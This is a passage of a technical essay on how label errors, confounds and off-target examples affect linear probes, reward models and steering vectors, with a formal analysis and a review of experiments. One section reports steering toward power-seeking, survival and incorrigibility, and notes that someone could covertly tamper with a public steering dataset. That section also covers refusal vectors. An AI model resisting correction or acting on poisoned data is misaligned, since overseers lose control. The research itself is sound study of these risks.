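where $g_i$ is the push from example $i$, positive for a right label and negative for a flipped one. At these signal-to-noise ratios, $\sigma_p^2 d/n$ is larger than $\|\mu\|^2$, so memorization grows faster at first. With clean labels the network soon fits every example from its private noise, the pushes fade, and the signal stops growing. Fresh flips repeatedly knock back $\rho_i$, which depends on a single label, and these random multiplications shrink it just as they shrank $c$ in the squared model. The flips largely cancel in $\gamma$, which averages over all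 $n$ examples. Memorization therefore levels off while the signal keeps growing.

The theorem sets no minimum learning rate, but this argument seems to need one. With tiny steps, the flips also average out for each example separately. Training would then stall with the signal still weak, once the right and flipped labels balanced on every example. The factor $\lambda$ in Damian and colleagues' result also goes to zero with the learning rate.

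Huang and colleagues' experiments used ordinary step sizes. In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% label flips, training on clean labels reached a loss near zero but tested poorly, while training on flipped labels hovered around a loss of 0.5 and its test accuracy kept rising. They also trained VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG-19, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with noise added to the fine detail. Over 5,000 passes, 20% fresh label flips gave higher test accuracy than clean labels at every level of image noise, and the gap widened as the image noise grew. The test images came from the same dataset, so the experiment shows a gain in learning from scarce, noisy data but provides little evidence about transfer to new domains.

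The squared activation stands in for training two layers at once. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained both layers of a network with no activation function. Wide networks often train in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Zhang and colleagues prove that label noise shrinks the first layer's weights until the network leaves this regime, after which its neurons align with the true solution. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fresh label flips at rates of 5%, 10% and 20% raised test accuracy by around 1.5%. This gain is much smaller than the one HaoChen and colleagues found, probably because large batches had not already lowered the network's accuracy.

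### The same errors, left in place

Fixed label errors have the opposite effect in a very similar model. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two-part examples but flips some labels once, before training. In the first stage, the network learns the signal and fits the correctly labeled examples but not the mislabeled ones. If training continues until the loss is near zero, the network memorizes the private noise of many mislabeled examples. The test error is then at least half the flip rate, so if 20% of labels are wrong, at least 10% of test predictions are too. The test examples reuse noise from the training set, which makes memorization more harmful than it would be on entirely new texts. Stopping training at the end of the first stage avoids this harm.

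An example with a fixed wrong label pushes its $\rho_i$ the same way at every step, so nothing reverses the memorization. Whether label noise regularizes depends on whether the model can fit the errors. Blanc and colleagues point out that fresh noise is equivalent to a fixed dataset that contains every example twice, once with its target raised and once with it lowered by the same amount. No model can fit both copies. By the same reasoning, a dataset with ten copies of each text, one of them mislabeled, would act much like 10% fresh flips. A typical contrastive dataset has one copy of each text and far fewer texts than the model has weights, so the model can memorize the wrong labels.

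### Mean differences and linear probes

A mean difference involves no training steps, so there is nothing to drift. Redrawn flips, like fixed ones, leave its direction unchanged on average.

Fresh flips do affect a logistic probe, but only through their average. For an example with score $z = y(w^\top h + c)$, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\log(1+e^{-z}) + p\log(1+e^{z})$$

This is label smoothing, a common technique that replaces the label 1 with a softer target such as 0.9. The loss is lowest at a score of $z = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ at a 10% flip rate. Training with smoothed labels therefore pushes the probe's score for every example toward 2.2, lowering scores that are above it and raising those below.

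*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that smoothing changes the probe's direction as well as its length. Without smoothing, on data that a plane can separate, the probe approaches the direction with the widest gap between the closest examples of the two classes. With smoothing and Gaussian data, the best direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which in the toy model is the covariance-corrected direction $t + 0.33\,s$. Flipping 20% of the labels moved the logistic direction from $t + 0.23\,s$ to $t + 0.31\,s$ because smoothing pulls it toward this discriminant, which contains more of the confound.

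Smoothing can still help when data are scarce. Beck and colleagues prove that if the signal has the same strength in every example, a smoothed probe finds it perfectly whenever there are more examples than dimensions. Without smoothing, the probe needs twice as many examples. They also trained linear classifiers on frozen ResNet-18 features to tell planes from cats, using a penalty on squared scores in place of label smoothing. Adding the penalty raised accuracy sharply, but its strength made little difference.

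Most activation probes fall outside the range where this guarantee holds. A team with 500 pairs has 1,000 examples, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in a large model's activations. A team that reduces the dimensions first could benefit, but it has no reason to flip labels, because setting the targets to 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same expected loss as flipping 10% of labels at random, without the randomness.

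### Fully fine-tuned reward models

Of the learners discussed here, the network results might apply only to a reward model whose layers all train. Fresh noise would mean swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random tenth of the pairs at each step. The expected loss would then be lowest at a score gap of $\ln 9$, and widening the gap further would raise it.

However, the drift can take many steps. In Blanc and colleagues' experiments, the number of steps grew with the inverse square of the learning rate, so a rate ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. Fine-tuning usually uses small learning rates and few passes over the data, and a network that stays close to its pretrained weights is nearly in the lazy regime, where the trace hardly changes. If training makes only one pass, the model sees each label once, so fixed and fresh errors are equivalent. The model then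 has little chance to memorize the errors, but it may not train long enough to drift much either.

There is some evidence against smoothing for language models too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes experiments in which softening the training labels did not improve generalization.

| Learner | Flips redrawn at every step | Errors fixed in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
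| Mean difference | Clean direction on average, but shorter | Same average direction, estimated less precisely |
| Logistic probe | Label smoothing | Memorized when dimensions outnumber examples |
| Network with several trained layers | Less memorization, drift toward flat solutions | Signal first, then memorized errors |
| Fine-tuned reward model | Perhaps as for other networks, if training is long | Memorized over many passes, much less in one |

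### Private noise and shared confounds

Even where fresh noise works, it suppresses only features specific to individual examples. Suppose Huang and colleagues' examples had a third part, a confound like the instruction to be honest or dishonest. Its coefficient would average over all $n$ examples, as the signal's does. Early in training, flips would therefore weaken the confound and the concept by the same factor, as they do in a mean difference. The network would memorize fewer names and subjects but still learn the wording of the template. In some settings, label noise makes a network rely more on such a confound.

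The drift toward flat solutions does not reliably favor the concept either. In the squared model, suppose the concept has strength 2, the confound has strength 1, and the two always agree. A perfect fit that uses only the concept has a weight of ½ and a trace of 8, while one that uses only the confound has a weight of 1 and a trace of 4. The confound-only fit is flatter, so fresh noise would lead the model to it.

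## When label noise strengthens spurious features

Label errors that stay fixed in the dataset can lead even a linear probe to favor a confound when the probe has more dimensions than examples, as most language-model probes do. Qiao and Low (2024) analyzed this case for linear classifiers in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. Their examples have a concept part and a long private part made of random numbers, like those of Huang and colleagues, plus a confound part.

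### Counting the examples a probe must memorize

With so many private dimensions, a probe can fit every label in its training set, including the incorrect ones. To do so, it has to use those dimensions to memorize the examples whose training labels its main feature doesn't predict.

A probe that goes by the concept disagrees with the recorded label only where that label flipped, which is a share ε of the examples. A probe that goes by the confound disagrees with correctly labeled counterexamples, a share $(1-\gamma)(1-\varepsilon)$, and with ordinary examples whose labels flipped, a share $\gamma\varepsilon$. The difference between the two probes is

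$$(1-\gamma)(1-\varepsilon) + \gamma\varepsilon - \varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The gap shrinks because a flipped counterexample has a wrong label that matches the confound. The concept probe has to memorize it, and the confound probe does not. For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.9, the counts are:

| Flip rate ε | Memorized by the concept probe | Memorized by the confound probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
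| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 420 | 20 |

The counts matter because gradient descent on separable data approaches the widest-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 for its recorded label. Memorizing an example adds a multiple of that example's private part to the probe's weights. In high dimensions the private parts are nearly orthogonal, so each memorized example adds about the same amount, $C$, to the squared length of the weight vector.

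Let $w^{(t)}$ be the best probe that uses only the concept and the private parts, and $w^{(s)}$ the best one that uses only the confound and the private parts. Write $w^{(t)}_t$ for the concept weights in the first and $w^{(s)}_s$ for the confound weights in the second. Qiao and Low's Theorem 4.2 states that if

$$\|w^{(t)}_t\|^2 - \|w^{(s)}_s\|^2 \;\ge\; n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\varepsilon)\,C$$

then, with high probability, $\|w^{(t)}\| \ge \|w^{(s)}\|$. The left side is the extra weight the concept needs if it is harder to pick out than the confound, and the right side is the memorization it saves. In the example above, the extra weight that cancels the concept's advantage falls from $100C$ with clean labels to $50C$ at ε = 0.25.

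The theorem assumes that the concept alone would separate the clean data perfectly, that the concept needs at least as much weight as the confound, and that there are far more private dimensions than examples. The right side grows with $n$, so more data favors the concept. More data does not have this effect on a mean difference. Qiao and Low show that with unlimited data, the concept classifier remains optimal at any flip rate below one half.

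### More errors without a new direction

Qiao and Low simulated 1,000 examples with 3,000 private dimensions. The concept and the confound were equally strong and agreed 99% of the time, which left ten counterexamples. With clean labels, logistic regression classified new counterexamples almost perfectly. As the flip rate rose, the error on counterexamples rose much more than the error on ordinary examples. More data reduced both errors. The results barely changed after a random projection mixed all the dimensions, so they are more relevant to language models, where a concept rarely has its own coordinates.

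The theorem compares two pure probes, but training can mix the features, and the paper notes that a mixture can be shorter than either. The toy model shows what such a mixture looks like. Take $a = b = 1$, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 examples, and replace the noise with a private part for each example. Each private part has a squared length of 100, spread over 4,000 dimensions, and we treat them all as orthogonal. If the probe puts weight $u$ on the concept and $v$ on the confound, example $i$ with recorded label $\tilde y_i$ must get the rest of its score, $\alpha_i$, from its private part. The shortest probe minimizes

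$$u^2 + v^2 + \frac{1}{100}\sum_i \alpha_i^2, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - \tilde y_i\,(u\,y_i + v\,z_i)$$

No example reaches a score of 1 from $u$ and $v$ alone, so the solution is the same as for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Because ridge weights are linear in the labels, random flips multiply both $u$ and $v$ by $1-2\varepsilon$ on average, and the direction stays at $t + 0.17\,s$.

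The memorized part does grow, however, and it adds random noise to the scores of new texts:

| Flip rate ε | Error on ordinary texts | Error on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% |

Noise causes more errors on counterexamples because the confound already lowers their scores, so less noise is enough to push them across the decision boundary. A rise in their error rate is therefore weak evidence that the probe relies more on the confound than before.

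In Qiao and Low's simulation, the direction seems to have moved too, since the boundaries they plotted tilt toward the confound as noise increases. This is probably because their concept and confound features vary within each class, so label flips dilute the influence of the counterexamples, as they did for logistic regression with plentiful data.

### Which probes are exposed

Memorization can make a classifier rely more on a confound even when every label is right. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on clean data with a confound that was five times as strong as the concept and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without private features, the classifier used the confound first and then shifted to the concept, because it could not fit the counterexamples any other way. With private features, it memorized the counterexamples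 and never shifted. They prove that, under these conditions, the classifier ends up following the confound on nearly every new example. Clean labels did not cause this problem in Qiao and Low's simulation, probably because the confound was no stronger than the concept.

Unregularized probes that fit every training example are therefore the most vulnerable to label noise. A mean difference cannot memorize examples, and random flips don't change its direction. A linear probe with a very strong penalty on its weights approaches the mean difference and is about as stable. But in the toy model, the penalty that protects the probe from label noise also gives it more of the confound, moving its direction from $t + 0.17\,s$ to $t + 0.8\,s$.

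Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find a similar trade-off for ridge regression. To measure reliance on the confound, they replace the concept part of an input with an unrelated one and compute how strongly the model's output varies with the original label. For large datasets, their formula for this quantity depends on the penalty λ and the covariance of the data, and has no term for label noise. Reliance grows with λ up to some point, and when examples far outnumber dimensions, the λ with the lowest test loss is below that point.

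Label noise can still strengthen the confound indirectly, through the choice of the penalty λ. Bombari and Mondelli's formula for the test loss implies that the best λ is larger when labels are noisier. A team that tunes λ on held-out data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for their probes, would then choose a stronger penalty, and its model would rely more on the confound. Qiao and Low also suspect that penalizing large weights may not help when labels are noisy.

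### Where the two bodies of theory part

Huang and colleagues proved that label noise improves generalization on data much like Qiao and Low's, but under two different assumptions. Huang and colleagues' data contain no confound, so once training suppresses memorization, only the concept is left to learn. They also draw new label flips at every training step, while Qiao and Low's flips stay fixed.

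| | Private noise only | Private noise and a shared confound |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh flips | A network memorizes less and learns the concept | None of these theorems applies |
| Fixed flips | A network learns the concept, then memorizes the errors | The concept loses part of its advantage over the confound |

Fresh flips might help against a confound in a network with several trained layers, since a network that cannot memorize counterexamples has to fit them some other way. They would not help a linear probe with more dimensions than examples. For such a probe, fresh flips amount to label smoothing, and the probe can still use the part of each example that no other example shares to give every example exactly the target score. In the toy model, the probe again ends at $t + 0.17\,s$.

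### Noise-robust training on benchmarks

If memorized errors are the problem, methods that resist memorization should do better on noisy data. Qiao and Low tested several methods that use the environment or group each example came from. One is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every training environment. When its penalty is large, IRM also reverses the gradient on an example if the model's prediction becomes too confident, which makes errors hard to memorize. Another is Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

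The results matched the theory on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with color as the confound. Color agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the environment, and in 10% of the test images. With 25% of labels flipped, ordinary training fit 75% of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy fell from 97% to 40%, which is worse than chance. IRM fit 27% of the wrong labels and had 73% test accuracy.

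The advantage did not carry over to real data. Waterbirds consists of photographs of land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird. CivilComments consists of online comments to classify as toxic or not, with mentions of identity groups as the confound. Qiao and Low classified the comments with a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model, so this experiment is their closest to a language-model probe. The table gives test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other two, which is accuracy on the combination of label and confound with the lowest accuracy.

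| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean labels | Ordinary training, 10% flips | IRM, 10% flips | Group DRO, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 97.1% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| CivilComments | 89.8% | 67.9% | 66.9% | 69.7% |

Qiao and Low offer three explanations. First, pretrained networks need few training steps, so they memorize less. When 25% of the labels were flipped in a version of Waterbirds with two environments, ordinary training fit only 35% of the wrong labels. Second, a real confound may be no easier to learn than the concept, and then the theorem's condition fails. Third, IRM needs environments that differ, but the strength of the confound differed by less than two percentage points between the two Waterbirds environments, compared with ten in ColoredMNIST.

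The first explanation gives little reason to think that probes are protected from label noise. A probe also starts from pretrained features, but an unregularized probe trained to convergence on a few hundred texts will still fit every wrong label.

I also doubt that these benchmark scores reveal much about the confound. With 25% of the labels flipped on Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 49% and an average accuracy of 50%, so it was close to guessing in every group. A network that relied on the background would have done well on matching images and badly on the rest. But Qiao and Low selected the version of each network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which favors a network that guesses over one that scores 95% on matching images and 30% on the others. This selection may therefore have hidden the failure that the theorem predicts.

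Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* that existing methods still lose accuracy as noise rises. They improved on these results by giving more weight to images whose features lie close to a text description of their class. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that methods which look for counterexamples among high-loss examples fail because wrong labels also cause high losses. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 240 are counterexamples, so flipping 10% of the labels creates about twice as many errors as there are counterexamples.

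Jo and colleagues instead give more weight to training images that resemble clean counterexamples with the same label. With 30% of Waterbirds labels flipped, this kept worst-group accuracy at 85%, while Group DRO's fell to 52%. However, the method takes its clean counterexamples from a validation set that has 599 of them, more than twice as many as the training set, so much of the gain may come simply from having those images.

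### Errors that fall on counterexamples

Label errors confined to counterexamples can reverse the concept's advantage in the count, which random flips can only shrink. If a share $q$ of the counterexamples have wrong labels and all other labels are right, the concept probe must memorize $(1-\gamma)q$ of the examples and the confound probe $(1-\gamma)(1-q)$. With 1,000 examples, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the concept probe must memorize 60 examples and the confound probe 40, although only 6% of all labels are wrong.

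Jo and colleagues tested this kind of noise on Waterbirds with an existing method that corrects each label by looking at similar examples. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88% when 10% of the counterexamples had wrong labels to 7.5% when 60% did. Their own method still reached 78%.

Such errors arise naturally when a model does the labeling. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, varying the share of counterexamples in the data the weak model labeled. When the weak model had not learned the confound, raising that share increased the strong model's improvement over the weak model. When the weak model had learned the confound, the improvement shrank as the share rose toward one half, probably because such a model mislabels many counterexamples, so adding more of them adds more errors that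 match the confound.

### Evidence from language models

Recent work on language models mostly studies label noise and confounds separately. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong labels with typing and grammar mistakes in the training text. Wrong labels hurt results the most in every model and task, while typing and grammar mistakes occasionally improved them slightly. A benefit from mistakes in the text is therefore not evidence that wrong labels help.

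*Reason to Rote* (2025) argues that models can memorize wrong labels without getting much worse at clean inputs. It distinguishes this from learning a confound, which does hurt performance on new kinds of data. Bayat and colleagues also saw harmless memorization in a regression task with noisy targets and no confound. Their model learned the true function and used small features unique to each example to fit the noise. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports harmful memorization in deep networks, which use certain parts of the model to memorize examples that contradict the spurious correlation.

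To test directly whether label noise makes language-model probes rely more on spurious features, researchers could flip labels in a dataset with a known confound and score the counterexamples separately. Kantamneni and colleagues' label-noise experiment used a single AUROC for each test set, which can stay high even when a probe gets most of a small group of counterexamples wrong.

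## Off-target examples in steering data

Random label flips only shorten a mean-difference direction and make it noisier. Off-target pairs can turn the direction toward the behavior they contrast instead, such as politeness when an honesty dataset includes a rude text paired with a polite one.

Suppose a share ε of the pairs is bad. If $\mu$ is the expected difference for the intended pairs and $\nu$ the expected difference for the bad ones, the mean difference is on average

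$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu + \varepsilon\,\nu$$

For random text, $\nu$ is close to zero and the vector only gets shorter. For swapped labels, $\nu = -\mu$, which scales the vector by $1-2\varepsilon$. For pairs that show another behavior, $\nu$ is that behavior's steering vector.

### Three kinds of bad pairs

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested all three cases on open Llama, Mistral and OLMo models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They steered toward six behaviors: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction (incorrigibility). Each behavior had 1,000 pairs of answers to two-option questions, 800 for building the vector and 200 for testing it. The score was how much more strongly the steered model favored the answer that shows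 the behavior. For each model and behavior, they chose a steering strength using the clean vector and used the same strength for every corrupted vector.

The table applies the formula to a dataset in which 30% of the pairs are bad, assuming that the two behaviors' vectors are equally long. Every push is in units of the clean vector's length. Anderson and colleagues measured the cosines of 0.80 and −0.67 between behaviors in their Llama model.

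| What replaces 30% of the pairs | Push toward the intended behavior | Angle from the clean vector | Push toward the other behavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.70 | 0° | |
| Pairs with swapped labels | 0.40 | 0° | |
| Similar behavior (cosine 0.80) | 0.94 | 11° | 0.80, then 0.86 |
| Unrelated behavior (cosine 0) | 0.70 | 23° | 0, then 0.30 |
| Opposed behavior (cosine −0.67) | 0.50 | 24° | −0.67, then −0.17 |

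The experiments mostly agree with this account. Strings of random characters had little effect on steering even when they made up 40% of the pairs, and the vector got shorter but kept almost exactly the same direction. Swapped labels also mainly shortened the vector, and steering weakened noticeably on most behaviors once more than about 20% of the labels were swapped. The two limits differ because, under the formula, 40% random text and 20% swapped labels both leave the vector at 60% of its clean length. Tuning the steering strength after building the vector would almost eliminate either problem.

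The size of the training sets also helped. By the rule $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, 800 pairs with 20% swapped labels are equivalent to 288 clean pairs. Braun found that for most of 36 behavior datasets, about 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs.

Pairs from another behavior were more harmful because they changed the direction too. When Anderson and colleagues mixed incorrigibility pairs into the data for coordinating with other AIs, steering toward coordination got weaker and the score for incorrigibility rose. Part of that rise is probably because the clean coordination vector makes the model more willing to accept correction, and the mixed vector does this less. If the clean vectors for the two behaviors are equally long, the mixture starts to promote incorrigibility only when more than 40% of the pairs are off-target.

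Such a change is easy to miss. At moderate levels of corruption, the vector still produced its intended behavior, and scores on 100 general-knowledge questions hardly changed. Someone could therefore tamper with a public steering dataset so that vectors built from it have an extra effect. In some tests on Mistral and OLMo, however, the injected pairs did not raise the score for the injected behavior.

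### Repairing the average

One possible defense is to replace each of the two averages in a mean difference with a robust one, which limits the influence of unusual points. Anderson and colleagues got the best results from an estimator that Lee and Valiant published in 2022. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary mean and use it to find the central part of the data.
2. Give each point outside that part a lower weight the farther out it lies.
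3. Return the weighted average.

They applied it separately to the positive and negative activations. With up to 30% random text, the resulting vector steered as well as one built from the good pairs alone. With swapped labels, the method restored much of the vector's lost length, and steering nearly matched the clean vector's until 40% of the pairs were swapped. It also removed most of the effect of pairs from an opposed behavior.

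The estimator was much less dependable when the two behaviors were similar. When power-seeking pairs made up part of a wealth-seeking dataset, it moved the vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did, because it treated the wealth-seeking activations as outliers. The estimator uses only the positions of the points, so it can give the intended examples lower weights if they are more spread out than the injected ones.

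Most other robust estimators did no better than the ordinary mean, and one that deletes outliers often found none. The theory behind these methods typically requires bell-shaped data and far more examples than dimensions, but the datasets had 800 pairs and an activation can have 4,096 dimensions. Too little data isn't the whole explanation, because with 8,068 training pairs the results varied less from run to run, but corruption still did about as much harm and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of it.

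### When the wrong behavior improved steering

In several cases, replacing some pairs with pairs from a similar behavior raised the score for the intended behavior. Anderson and colleagues guess that this reflects "better generalization to a set of related concepts". Of their results, this comes closest to supporting the idea that impure data give more general directions.

I doubt it does. The score came from 200 test questions in the same dataset as the training pairs, so it could not show whether the vector worked in new settings. The 800 training pairs also left little sampling error for extra data to remove.

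A longer vector is one possible reason for the gains, because the steering strength stayed fixed. By the formula, the push toward the intended behavior exceeds that of the clean vector whenever

$$\rho\,\|\nu\| > \|\mu\|$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two behaviors' vectors. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 and the other behavior's vector is 1.5 times as long. Replacing 30% of the pairs then makes the push 6% stronger and turns the vector by 14 degrees. This explanation makes a prediction that can fail. The inequality cannot hold in both directions, so if power-seeking pairs help a wealth-seeking vector in this way, wealth-seeking pairs should weaken a power-seeking vector. Anderson and colleagues ran each pair of behaviors both ways, so their data could be used to check.

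Length is unlikely to explain all of the gains. The strength chosen for each clean vector was the largest at which the score was still rising, so a longer vector with the same direction might overshoot. Some of the gains may therefore come from the change in angle. But a better angle need not involve related concepts. In another experiment, artificial outliers in the activation space turned the vector toward a random direction, which represents no behavior. This usually weakened steering, with large variation between runs, but it sometimes raised the average score.

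The mixed vectors also pushed the model toward the added behavior. This is useful if a team wants one vector for a family of related behaviors, but a team that wants wealth-seeking without power-seeking now has a less specific vector. Being less specific doesn't mean the vector works on wealth-seeking in more situations.

To tell generality apart from a stronger push, a team could build four vectors for wealth-seeking from equally many pairs:

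- one from the clean pairs;
- one in which power-seeking pairs replace 30% of them;
- one in which wealth-seeking pairs from other sources replace the same 30%;
- the clean vector, turned by the same angle as the power-seeking mixture but in a random direction.

The experiment would tune the strength of each vector separately on the original questions, then test all four on wealth-seeking in settings that none of the training pairs covers. If the power-seeking mixture beats the clean vector only before tuning, its advantage came from stronger steering. If the randomly turned vector does as well, the related behavior does not explain the gain. If the mixture from other sources does best, variety helped rather than the off-target behavior. The results would support the guess only if the power-seeking mixture did best in the new settings after tuning.

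### Narrow data

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested the opposite problem, in which all the examples are on target but most are about one topic. They gave every steering vector the same length and tried a range of strengths, so stronger steering cannot explain their results.

Xenos and colleagues used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that measures whether a steering vector can introduce a concept, such as dog training, into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction, and the score combines the three ratings. For each concept, they compared a dataset with a natural mix of topics to one of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

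The baseline direction was the average activation for the concept minus the average over all the concepts. Its score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data. The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so its component along that direction was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. Removing the topic direction brought the score back up to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the drop.

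Their own method removes the topic without first identifying it. For each concept, it measures how far activations spread from the overall average in every direction, then subtracts $r$ times the average spread of the other concepts. It keeps the directions with the largest remainder and projects the steering vector onto them. To see why this can work, take the toy model and let $z = \pm 1$ be the topic, with strength $b$. Since $z^2 = 1$, every concept's activations have a mean squared spread of $b^2$ along the topic direction, whatever their mix of topics. Only the target concept's activations have a spread of $a^2$ along the concept direction. The subtraction leaves $a^2$ along the concept direction and $(1-r)\,b^2$ along the topic direction, and the latter is zero or negative when $r$ is at least 1.

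On the skewed data, the projected vector scored 0.543, almost as high as the baseline with a natural mix of topics. That was 88% of the projected vector's own score on the natural mix, which implies a score there of about 0.62. Balanced data and the correction each helped, and using both gave the best result.

Examples of other behaviors help this method because they are labeled as something else, which lets the correction learn what varies for reasons unrelated to the target. Mixing the same examples into the target's own data would add that unrelated variation to it. A few such behaviors were enough. On a separate set of 20 concepts, most of the improvement came from the first 5 to 10 comparison concepts, and going from 20 to 50 made the score slightly worse.

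The drop from 0.565 to 0.306 probably overstates the danger for matched pairs, where the shared topic cancels out. Xenos and colleagues' baseline compared a concept with other concepts, so the topic did not cancel out. Matched pairs that are all about insider trading can still give a direction specific to how people lie about trading, but steering with it should not make the model talk about trading.

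The narrowest possible dataset has one example. A team can use gradient descent, instead of averaging activations, to find a vector that makes the model give a chosen answer to that one prompt. Anderson and colleagues list this one-shot method among the alternatives to the mean difference. They note that, in general, such alternatives take more work to implement and have not been shown to do much better.

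More data of the same kind does not necessarily make an optimized vector general. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimized a vector on 48,000 examples of a numerical task whose inputs were four integers. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on altered ones, such as the same numbers written as English words.

### Agreement between pairs

Off-target pairs may pull a vector in different directions, so a team might look for pairs that agree with one another. Braun tested whether agreement predicts good steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 training pairs for each of the 36 behaviors. He measured agreement as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Behaviors with a higher average cosine had larger steering effects and fewer test inputs that the vector pushed the wrong way.

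When pair differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and make the steering vector shorter. For the most steerable behaviors, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the vector, and for the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences are equally long, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even for the most steerable behaviors, a typical difference pointed about 60 degrees away from the vector.

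Deleting the pairs that disagree will not necessarily improve steering, because low agreement can have different causes. If the pairs are off-target, deleting them helps. If they are correct but come from varied domains, deleting them may make the vector narrower. If the behavior has no single direction in the model, deleting pairs cannot solve the problem.

Agreement among pairs can rise without improving steering. Braun's seven prompt formats steered about equally well, even though adding an instruction to show or avoid the behavior made the pairs' differences much more consistent. With some formats, a vector built from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector on most datasets. Yet across all datasets, each format pushed 29% to 43% of test inputs the wrong way. The pairs may have agreed mainly because they all contained the same kind of instruction.

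Some failures have little to do with impure data. In 2024, Tan and colleagues randomized whether the answer that showed the behavior was option A or option B, so that the letter would cancel out of the vector. The vectors still worked better when the target answer had one letter rather than the other, and which letter worked better depended on the behavior. On some datasets, this bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" explained a large part of the variation in how well the vectors worked across inputs.

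Tan and colleagues also found that a vector transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behavior and relative steerability. Even a weak relationship is a drawback, because people often use steering to get behavior the model does not normally show.

Steerability also correlated at 0.77 between two quite different models, so Tan and colleagues called it mostly a property of the dataset. Anderson and colleagues cite this as evidence that dataset quality and generality matter most. But each behavior had only one dataset, so we cannot tell whether high steerability comes from good examples or from a behavior that is easy to steer.

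### Several datasets for one behavior

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, make that missing comparison for one behavior, refusing harmful requests. They built refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, each from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers, and tested them on five other benchmarks. The score is the share of prompts on which at least one tested strength switches the model's response between refusal and compliance. This is generous, because a team using the vector would have to choose one strength. As in the topic experiment, all vectors had the same length.

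They also pooled the seven datasets and drew examples either at random or by taking those with the highest or lowest membership scores, which estimate how likely it is that the model saw an example in training. These scores tend to be high for text that resembles the model's own answers. Of the two models, Tülu-3-8B was trained on three of the seven datasets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on none of them as far as is known. In the table, "Consensus" is the average rank across several membership scores, and Min-K%++ is one such score.

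| Source of the 256 examples | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dataset | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| Average of the seven single datasets | 0.919 | 0.860 |
| Worst single dataset | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Random draws from the pool | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Top-ranked by consensus | 0.979 | 0.837 |
| Bottom-ranked by consensus | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Top-ranked by Min-K%++ | 0.974 | 0.489 |
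| Bottom-ranked by Min-K%++ | 0.941 | 0.915 |

With the same number of examples, a random draw from the pool did better than the average single dataset on both models, beating five of the seven on Tülu and six on Llama. The best single dataset did slightly better than the pool, but a team would not know in advance which one it was. Pooling therefore mainly reduced the risk of choosing a poor source. The labels followed the recorded answers, so the result supports using varied examples but not mislabeled ones. It may also not extend to other concepts, since the truth directions that Ying and colleagues found to work in every domain steered worse than domain-specific ones.

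Selecting examples by rank helped little or made results worse. On Tülu, the top-ranked examples scored higher than the bottom-ranked ones, but all the scores were close to the maximum, and the top-ranked examples' score fell within the range of ten random draws. On Llama, the top-ranked examples did worse than random ones. Those chosen by Min-K%++ made the model's output break down on 41% of prompts, compared with 4% for random draws.

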